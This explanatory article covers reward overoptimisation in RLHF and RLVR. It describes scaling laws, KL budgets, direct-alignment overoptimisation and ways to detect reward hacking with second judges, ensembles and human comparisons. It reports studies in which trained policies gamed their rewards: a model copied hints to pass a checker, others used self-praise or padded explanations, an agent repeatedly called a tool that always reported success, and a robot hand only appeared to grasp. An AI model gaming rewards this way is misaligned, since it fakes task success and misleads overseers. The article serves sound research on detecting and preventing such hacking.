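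The position of the RL peak depends strongly on the coefficients because their ratio is in the exponent. Lowering b from 0.20 to 0.18 would move the RL peak from 20 to 35 nats, but the best-of-n peak only from 4 to 4.9. A small error in fitting the early part of an RL run can therefore cause a large error in the predicted peak.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger than for the RL formula. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held. They also extrapolated the RL formula from lower to higher KL, but they had already seen the full RL curves when they chose it. The RL formula can't be right near the start of training, since its slope there is infinite. Versions with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

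The proxy reward kept rising, roughly in proportion to d, while the gold reward turned down. Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted the proxy reward well. Of the two, a real run usually logs only the proxy reward, and its curve doesn't show where the gold reward peaks.

### Why the gold reward turns down

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses with a proxy reward one point higher then raises the gold reward by half a point on average, because noise accounts for the other half. The proxy overstates the improvement, but the gold reward still rises. Gao and colleagues call this *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. They associate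 it with the coefficient *a*, because it makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy.

The paper attributes most of the fall to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation moves the responses outside the range the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in those comparisons, and the proxy still rewards the extra length even though it no longer helps. This effect grows with distance from the reference, and the paper associates it with b.

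If this explanation is right, collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy and retraining the reward model during the run should help. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming, without testing it, that a and b stay the same after each retraining and that the distances d add up. Dividing a run of total distance d into k equal stages then adds b·d·log k to the final gold reward. This gain comes entirely from weakening the b term, so retraining doesn't reduce the part of the error that a captures. The formula must also fail for large enough k, because the predicted gain grows without limit.

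The paper also warns against extrapolating the curves to stronger models. The curves might not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model, and the models in these experiments were too weak to do this.

### The effect of reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold rewards. In the RL runs, the same value of *a* fitted every proxy size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. According to the formula, a smaller *b* makes gold reward peak higher and at a higher KL, so with a larger proxy the policy can move further from the reference before gold reward starts to fall. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size.

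More training data also helped, though less predictably. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models did not need noticeably less data to pass this threshold, but the researchers say this contradicts other internal findings and may be specific to their setup. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold reward, whereas training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially.

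Policy size had a surprisingly weak effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Both reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Two sizes are too few to establish a rule, and later evidence suggests that size does matter. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that the usable KL budget differed between model sizes in RLHF runs with Pythia, a family of open models. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably while using only a small budget.

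### Why RL spends more KL for the same gain

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it reached a higher KL before the gold reward fell. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarisation, RL typically reached a KL of about 10 nats before true quality began to decline. Best-of-n would need n of about 60,000 to reach that KL.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two methods search. Best-of-n only selects among responses sampled from the reference model, so its KL grows with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this KL may come from changes to the responses that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward.

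The extra KL probably comes from the way PPO changes a network step by step, since the RLHF objective does not require it. The objective's exact solution has the highest average proxy reward of any policy with the same KL, so best-of-n cannot beat it. Beirami and colleagues cite a later proof that best-of-n comes close to this optimum when n is large.

KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods, and a KL budget taken from a best-of-n experiment may be far too tight for a PPO run. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike. PPO started with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward.

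### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in one set of RL runs, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. When they plotted gold reward against KL, the curves for the different penalties overlapped. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, where the gold reward was about the same as when an unpenalised run reached that KL. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

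The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, so the gap between the two grew, and the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments. Someone watching only the proxy reward and KL would have judged the penalised runs to be better.

The paper warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's clipping also slows the growth of KL, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, though the researchers did not know why. The finding therefore doesn't show that a penalty is useless. A penalty slows the drift automatically, while early stopping works only if someone notices when to stop. In the runs that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* describes, a well-tuned penalty let KL grow at first and then slowed its growth, though the result depended on the coefficient.

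Other ways of restraining a run may do more than stop it early. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) periodically replaced the reference with the current policy during RLHF on a summarisation task. Training then ended in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters affect the reward less, and the reward model judged the policy's responses more accurately there. Penalising the size of the gradient directly worked better than a KL penalty in their RLHF and RLVR experiments. Their theory links flat regions to accurate rewards only under simplifying assumptions, including continuous responses, and it does not rule out flat regions where the reward model is inaccurate. Still, the results suggest the gold reward depends on how a policy moved away from the reference as well as on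 how far.

### The same curve without a reward model

*Direct alignment* methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, train the policy on preference pairs with an ordinary loss function, without a reward model or an RL loop. One might expect these methods to avoid overoptimisation, because they have no separate reward model to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms do not avoid overoptimization. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained each combination of model size and method at seven values of β to get a range of KL values. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's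 summary to the one in the dataset.

For DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. With weak KL constraints, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL kept growing. IPO was less prone to this early decline than DPO and SLiC. At the same settings, the smallest model reached much higher KL than the larger ones and overoptimised almost immediately, which is further evidence against using a single KL budget for all policy sizes.

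Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which they used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data support a rise and fall but don't show which formula describes it better, and the two formulas can put the peak in different places when extrapolated.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the loss function constrains the policy. Preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in those pairs. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability, and the data contain one preference for each over the other. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy also gives A and B equal probability. The policy could give each one half, or give each almost nothing and put the rest on a response C that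 no annotator has seen. In small test problems, all three methods moved probability to such unseen responses.

The usual training statistics, loss and accuracy at ranking preference pairs, had no clear relationship with win rate for DPO or SLiC models. IPO models showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

### How much KL the preference data can support

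Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but they had no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats per response, they argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } )

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. If K is well below log M, the policy could safely move further, but if K is well above it, the comparisons contain too little information to justify the extra movement.

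Their theorem describes a simplified world in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable as answers. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, while the optimised policy can use the comparisons in any way it likes. Its average gain then cannot exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

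The proof establishes the two limits separately, starting with the one involving K. Because the starting policy picks responses without regard to reward, its rewards are normally distributed around the mean. By a general inequality, a distribution within K nats of this distribution can raise the average by at most K/t + t·σ²/2, for any positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K).

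The second limit depends on M, the number of comparisons, which can include at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gives only an average reward. The policy therefore can't gain more than it would by always choosing the best suitable response among the 2M. About 2pM of them suit a given prompt, and the highest of that many normally distributed rewards is at most about σ·√(2·log(2pM)) above the mean.

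A policy can come close to this ceiling. The researchers show this by comparing every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses, which ranks the whole group and lets the policy choose the best response that suits the prompt. For large M and K, this construction comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. Random errors in the labels do not change the ceiling, though they can increase the number of comparisons needed to approach it.

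Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful KL by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. If every response suited every prompt (p = 1), a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the data limit from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the largest possible gain by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The bound levels off when K exceeds the data limit but never falls, because it describes the best any policy could achieve, including one that ignores the proxy where the data provide no information. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured happens because a real reward model gives confident scores in regions its training data do not cover.

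Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model judged 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They applied best-of-n to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They recorded the highest gold reward for each proxy.

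For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks and a line in log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The experiment therefore clearly shows that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but it gives little evidence for the square root at this size. With noise-free labels, the square-root form had a statistically significant advantage for the two larger proxies. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

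The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000, so the gains may come partly from more varied prompts. Each fit is also based on only ten trained reward models.

Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. Besides best-of-n, they used *exponential tilting*, which reweights the 8,192 sampled responses according to the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Tilting gave nearly the same fits, but it is an idealised form of RL, without the extra KL that PPO adds. The results support the claim that the useful amount of optimisation grows slowly with data, but they don't give a number of nats for a PPO or GRPO run. Tests with trained policies and human preferences are left to future work.

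### What a synthetic judge leaves out

These experiments all used a model to measure quality, and real annotators differ from such a judge in ways that affect the curve. People disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, tested the effect of this inconsistency by training policies on three kinds of labels: human choices, choices from a varied group of simulated annotators with random errors added, and choices from GPT-4 with a single prompt.

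With human labels and with the simulated group, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. With GPT-4's more consistent labels, win rates did not fall, although GPT-4 agreed with the human majority more often than the simulated group did. Best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO in the GPT-4 experiment, but human judges preferred PPO. A developer relying on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that optimisation could safely continue for much longer.

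Inconsistent labels can't be the only cause of overoptimisation, because Gao and colleagues took their labels from a perfectly consistent gold model and the gold reward still fell. Their proxy reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, whereas the models in *AlpacaFarm* started from one with 7 billion, so the results may differ partly because of how well the reward models could learn from their labels.

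A model used as judge may also share errors with the proxy. Gao and colleagues note that reward models can be substantially correlated, and their gold and proxy models had the same architecture. If both models score confident-sounding answers too highly, a policy that starts to sound more confident will gain reward on both, even if people would judge its answers to be worse. True quality would then peak at a lower KL than the measured gold reward does.

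Human labels can also be wrong. The paper illustrates this with a simulated robot hand trained from human feedback. The hand learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball, and the people judging it approved. An experiment that treats the judge's score as the truth cannot detect this kind of failure at any KL.

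## What the reward score reveals, and what needs a second judge

The mean proxy reward rises in almost any run where the optimiser works. It rises just as smoothly when the policy learns to write answers that score well without being better as when the answers improve.

### A pass rate that rose while correctness fell

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built an RLVR task in which they could measure both the checker's reward and whether the full answer was correct. Each prompt gives a six-digit string and a rule for replacing each 1 and 2 in it with a pair of digits, so the correct answer has 12 digits. The checker looks only at the last two. Each prompt also contains a 12-digit hint with the correct last two digits but errors earlier in the string. A policy that copies the hint passes the check without doing the task.

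The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers the checker rejects. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses, with no KL penalty. The results are averages over five runs, measured on prompts the model had not seen.

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that pass the checker | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct responses | 30.5% | 2.2% |
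| Wrong answers among those that pass | 56.2% | 97.8% |

Correctness fell in all five runs. With a different starting mixture, the pass rate rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

Correct answers and copied hints earn the same reward, so reward alone does not determine which becomes more common. Moya and colleagues derive two effects that do. First, accepted responses influence the model's parameters in proportion to how often the policy writes them, so hacks have more influence once they are common. Second, because all responses share the same parameters, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can favour hacks even more, though it can also work against them. In a small simulated problem that started with 10% hacks among the accepted responses, correctness and reward rose together. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it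 fell throughout. Quality can therefore fall later in a run even after a period in which it improved along with reward.

The language-model experiment shows how far the two can separate, but not how often they do, because the researchers taught the model the hack beforehand, put the hint in every prompt and chose a very weak checker.

The proof is more general and applies even to a log of everything from a run, including prompts, responses, scores, probabilities and gradients. Whether the accepted responses are correct has no effect on this log, because correctness never enters training. An alarm that uses only the log would therefore go off equally often with and without hacks. This includes alarms based on KL and entropy, which come from the same log.

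The proof applies to monitors that have no information about the task beyond the checker's verdicts. A person who reads a few responses and notices the copied hint has extra information, and Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit. Wrong answers made up 56% of accepted responses, so five random audits would have a 1.6% chance of finding none. If the share were 5%, it would take 59 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They also used audits to correct the training, by pushing the policy away from the hacks the audits found. With about 72 audits per run, covering a quarter of the accepted responses, correctness ended at 95.2%.

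### Slope and sudden jumps

The training score still gives some information about how the policy earns its reward. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, so plotting reward against √KL gives a nearly straight line for comparison. Mroueh's bound limits how much the mean reward can rise at a given KL. If rewards for the reference model's responses have a standard deviation of 1.5 and no heavy tails, a KL of 8 nats per response can raise the mean by at most 1.5 × √(2 × 8) = 6 points. A larger gain means that the KL estimate is wrong or that the reward model gives extreme scores to a few rare responses.

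If the line bends upwards, the policy is gaining more reward than before for the same amount of movement, perhaps because its outputs now contain more of a feature that the reward model overvalues. A straight line doesn't show that the policy is still improving, since the proxy reward in Gao's runs kept rising while the gold reward fell.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a policy finds such a feature. In rubric-based RL, an LLM judge scores each response against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B this way and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They logged the score without the bonus separately so they could tell when hacking began. Hacking began in six of eight runs, between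 steps 68 and 478. In five of those six, the chosen feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps, and the proxy reward rose too.

The exception was a bonus for a rigid output format. Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66% of the time even when prompted to, compared with 95% or more for the other features. A difficult hack can therefore spread slowly and produce no jump.

The policy learned shortcuts sooner when they were more common in good answers early in training. In the instruction-following runs, it began to exploit a bonus for certain words at step 116, and those words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy began to exploit it only at step 478. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that the earliest hacks may also be the hardest to tell from progress.

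A jump in reward can have a harmless cause, such as a new mix of prompts. In RLVR, the pass rate also jumps when the policy learns to put its final answer in the box that the checker reads. Reading some responses from just before and just after the jump usually shows what caused it.

### Splitting the score by component and prompt

If the reward has several parts, plotting each one separately shows where a gain comes from. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. The share of rubric criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% among those that ask for something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% among those that check for errors or unwanted content. The first group carried 90% of the weight, so the total rose by about 13 points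 and hid the decline in the second.

Splitting the reward by prompt type can help in a similar way. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts. A policy can satisfy them everywhere by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. Real skill tends to grow faster on some topics than on others, so if the reward rises equally on every type of prompt at once, that is a reason to look for a change of style.

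### Length and format as symptoms

Increasing length is the best-known symptom of reward hacking in RLHF, because annotators and reward models often prefer longer answers. To test for it, one can group responses by length and compare each group's mean reward before and after training. Suppose that 80% of responses are short, with a mean reward of 1, and 20% are long, with a mean reward of 2. If training reverses these proportions, the overall mean rises from 1.2 to 1.8, although neither short nor long answers score better than before. The comparison works best between responses to the same prompt, since some questions need longer answers. The same method works for bullet points, headings or any other feature a program can count.

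Longer responses don't prove reward hacking, because a better answer may need to be longer. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, responses became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. The number of incorrect claims is better evidence of hacking than length.

A policy can also hack its reward without writing longer responses. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, by naming the features of the request that mattered. They could evaluate the program on all 124,416 possible requests, so they knew which features mattered and could give each explanation a true score. One of their proxies checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so adding extra features could never make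 an explanation fail. In two runs, the number of named features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, while the explanations shrank from 65 to 57 words and from 68 to 58. A length chart would have shown nothing suspicious, but a count of named features revealed the hack within the first third of training. Choosing what to count requires some idea of what the proxy fails to penalise.

### Spread within a GRPO group

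The spread of the scores shows whether the policy can still learn from the reward. GRPO calculates each advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, as shown below for groups of four.

| Scores of four responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.9025 | 0.0043 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
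| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Identical scores give no gradient from the reward. As the second row shows, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the score differences, so a gap of 0.01, which may be only noise in a judge's score, moves the policy as much as the gap between a pass and a fail.

Ties become common as the policy improves. With eight responses per prompt and a per-prompt pass rate of 50%, all eight get the same score less than 1% of the time. This rises to 43% at a 90% pass rate and 92% at a 99% pass rate.

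The standard deviation over a whole batch can't reveal tied scores within a group, because it also includes differences between prompts. If the policy always passes half of the prompts and always fails the other half, the batch has a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for scores of 0 and 1, but every group is tied, so the policy learns nothing. Only the within-group metrics in a GRPO log show these ties.

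For one of their proxies, Arunkumar and colleagues checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. The policy could already pass this check, so the reward reached its maximum almost at once and 137 of the 150 training steps had no learning signal. The true score started at 0.731 and ended at 0.714, a difference within the margin of error. In a repeat with different training software, one run with this proxy ended with a true score 0.094 lower than that of a run trained on the true score, though its proxy reward was still near the maximum.

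### The slide-writing agent

A large spread can also mislead. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to research a topic and build a slide presentation with 14 tools. The reward combined programmatic checks with scores from an LLM judge. They used GRPO with two responses per prompt and set β to 0. With two responses, any difference in score, however small, produces advantages of +1 and −1.

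| Training steps | Mean reward | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | −1.188 to −0.750 |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | −1.063 to −0.250 |
| 200–249 | −0.593 | −0.875 to −0.188 |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | −0.688 to 0.000 |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | −0.313 to 0.000 |

At step 200, the model completed 95.8% of its test presentations, with an average quality of 0.724 out of 1. At step 300, it completed none. It took two useful actions and then called the `review_deck` tool on each of the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000, it was calling that tool on all 35 turns and making no slides. The mean reward improved throughout this collapse. `review_deck` always reports success, whatever the state of the presentation, and each successful call earned a bonus of 0.01. Tools that do real work can fail, and failures carried penalties.

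Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam first took the high variance at step 300 as a sign of healthy diversity. When they tested the model, they found that the variance came from leftover behaviour of the original model. Just two behaviours can produce high variance, even if neither produces a slide. If a policy makes the safe call 76% of the time, for a reward of about 0, and fails at something else 24% of the time, for a reward of −1, its mean reward is −0.24 and its standard deviation is 0.43. Variance is largest when an old behaviour and a new one are about equally common, so it tends to peak in the middle of a switch, whether the new behaviour is good or bad.

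The highest reward was a better clue, because from step 300 onwards it stayed at exactly 0.000, the score for a successful call that changed nothing. Counting the calls to each tool, or the slides made, would have shown the collapse directly.

### The gap between proxy and gold

Scoring the same responses with a better judge, whose verdicts are never used in training, measures the problem directly. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when Claude Sonnet 4.6's score peaked at 31.2%. Its score then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak near step 200 to step 600.

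The stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token. If the evaluation set is the size of a training batch, using that judge every 20 steps roughly doubles the cost of judging, while using it every step would multiply the cost by about 21.

Yang and colleagues advise against interpreting the size of the gap between the two judges' scores, because one judge may simply be more lenient. That judge may score higher by a constant amount, or it may credit a fixed share of all failed criteria, in which case the gap changes with quality. Neither kind of leniency can make one score rise while the other falls. A gold judge whose own errors change as the policy changes could produce that pattern, so the researchers also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited. Those criteria pointed to template-like shortcuts.

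For reward models, direction matters even more, since two of them usually score on different scales and the difference between their scores means nothing.

Mahmoud and colleagues use a more sensitive measure, the *exploitation rate*. At each checkpoint, they look at the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three judges on a stronger panel reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

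Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria, measured against the panel's majority vote. This error rate on ordinary answers poorly predicted the share of new gains that would be false, because training reinforces answers that the judge wrongly credits.

An exact true score leaves no doubt about the second judge. The access-control policy that learned to name extra features ended with a proxy score of 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The policy's true score ended 0.218 below that of the runs trained on the true score, but in ten repetitions with other software the shortfall was between 0.017 and 0.096.

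### When two judges share an error

Outside such experiments, the second judge is itself a proxy. Write q for the true quality of a response, s for the error that both judges make, and u and v for their separate errors:

proxy reward = q + s + u

second score = q + s + v

gap = u − v

The shared error s cancels out of the gap between the two judges' scores. If the policy learns to exploit this error, both scores rise and the run looks successful. A second judge is useful to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's.

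**Held-out reward models** are the cheapest second judge. A second reward model, trained on different comparisons or from a different starting point, scores the same rollouts. Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that a policy trained against one reward model could fail to improve when scored by another trained on the same data. Such a gap is good evidence of overoptimisation, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence against it, because annotators who prefer long answers pass that preference on to both models.

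**Disagreement within an ensemble** is the spread in the scores that several reward models give the same response. Suppose three models score one response 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 1.2, 2.0 and 4.5. The second response has the higher mean, but only because one model scores it far higher than the others do. If disagreement grows during training, the policy is increasingly producing responses whose scores the preference data do not determine.

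Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built this signal into the reward by using either the lowest score in the ensemble or the mean score minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, neither version showed overoptimisation. With PPO, both versions reduced it, but removing it completely also required a small KL penalty. The gold reward they used to measure overoptimisation was itself a reward model.

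Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles. They found that ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all members made similar errors. The members agree on such errors, so disagreement stays low while the policy exploits them.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one shared network and reached a gold reward similar to that of three full models. Given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about pretraining, members that share nearly all their parameters are likely to share more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a reward model built from several expert subnetworks, also describes methods that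 average the parameters of several reward models into one. This may make the reward more robust, but the averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to monitor.

**A stronger model as judge** catches many errors that a weak judge misses, but it can also reward habits the policy picked up in training. In experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, a policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, against 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge favored its habits.

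A second judge also needs different criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-OSS-120B, its score and the panel's rose together, so the gap between them didn't reveal a problem. Using the medical rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts. When judges from the same panel compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained model higher for completeness but lower for factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. The training judge and the panel had used the same incomplete rubrics, so neither score accounted for what the rubrics omitted.

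Developers can test a judge before they train against it. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality, some of them padded or wrong, and measured how often each proxy scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. The rate was 21% for the proxy that the policy learned to exploit by padding, and 50%, the same as chance, for the proxy that checked only the decision. The rate for an LLM judge was 9%, and its scores were slightly too low on average. The policy trained against that judge reached a true score of 0.865, about level with the 0.871 from training on the true score itself. This is a single run, but it fits the way GRPO works, since a judge that ranks responses correctly can score them all too high or too low without much harm.

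Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to do without a second judge. They had the policy answer each question with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same text was under the policy without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score, and it signalled a stopping point within 100 steps of the panel's. But it measures answers against the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. Other detectors use the internal representations of the reward model or the policy.

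### How many human comparisons it takes

**Periodic human comparison** comes closest to measuring the quality that developers want. People see the policy's answer next to one from a fixed baseline model and choose the better one. They can also share errors with the reward model, since it learned from judgements like theirs, but a more common problem is collecting enough judgements.

Suppose that the policy beat the baseline 60% of the time at one checkpoint and that its true win rate has since fallen to 55%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of comparisons needed at each checkpoint is

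n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.60 · 0.40 + 0.55 · 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

The first factor comes from the error rates chosen for the test, the second is the sampling variance of the two win rates, and the denominator is the squared difference between them. The total across both checkpoints is about 3,060 comparisons. With only 200 at each checkpoint, the test would detect the fall about 17% of the time, so a stable win rate in a small evaluation is weak evidence that quality hasn't fallen.

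| Design | Total comparisons |
|---|---|
| Each checkpoint against the baseline, on different prompts | 3,060 |
| Each checkpoint against the baseline, on the same prompts | 1,530 |
| Old checkpoint directly against new checkpoint | 750 |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two checkpoints' results on the same prompt. The third assumes the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of preferences in RLHF. Under that model, if the old checkpoint wins 60% of the time against a common baseline and the new one wins 55%, the old checkpoint beats the new one 55.1% of the time. Comparing the checkpoints directly avoids measuring two noisy win rates and subtracting them.

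Careless or inconsistent judgements increase the number of comparisons needed. If annotators pick the wrong answer at random 20% of the time, true win rates of 60% and 55% appear as 56% and 53%. The design with different prompts then needs about 4,320 comparisons at each checkpoint instead of 1,530. An LLM judge can supply that many at little cost, but a larger sample reduces only random error, not any error that the judge shares with the proxy.

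## What entropy reveals about collapse and lost variety

A policy can score well with every judge and still give nearly the same answer every time, because judges evaluate one response, or two side by side, and a loss of variety doesn't lower their scores. The usual metric for variety is entropy, which takes little extra compute because the training code already calculates the probabilities it uses. But "entropy" refers to several quantities, which can move in opposite directions.

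### Three kinds of entropy

*Token entropy* is the policy's uncertainty about its next token. If the policy gives token a the probability p(a), the entropy at that position is

H = −Σ_a p(a) · log p(a)

The entropy at a token position is zero when the policy is certain of the next token and log 2, or 0.69 nats, when two tokens each have probability 0.5. A chart labelled "entropy" usually shows the average over all positions in the rollouts.

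*Response entropy* is the entropy of the policy's distribution over whole responses to a prompt. It is the average of −log π(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy, and it equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a response.

*Answer entropy* ignores the wording. For a mathematics problem, the code groups the rollouts by final answer and applies the same formula to the share of each answer. A small GRPO group gives only a rough estimate. With eight rollouts, the estimate can't exceed log 8, or about 2.1 nats, and on average it is lower than the true entropy.

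Suppose three policies answer the same arithmetic question. Policy A picks one of four 20-token wordings with equal probability and always answers 12. Policy B always uses the same 20-token wording and answers 12 or 15 with equal probability. Policy C picks one of four 200-token wordings with equal probability and, independently, answers 12 or 15 with equal probability.

| Policy | Token entropy | Response entropy | Answer entropy |
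|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.069 | 1.39 | 0 |
| B | 0.035 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.010 | 2.08 | 0.69 |

Policy A has the highest token entropy, although its answer never changes. Policy C's responses vary the most, but it has the lowest token entropy because its uncertainty is spread over ten times as many tokens. Token entropy can therefore fall without any loss of variety if responses grow longer during a run.

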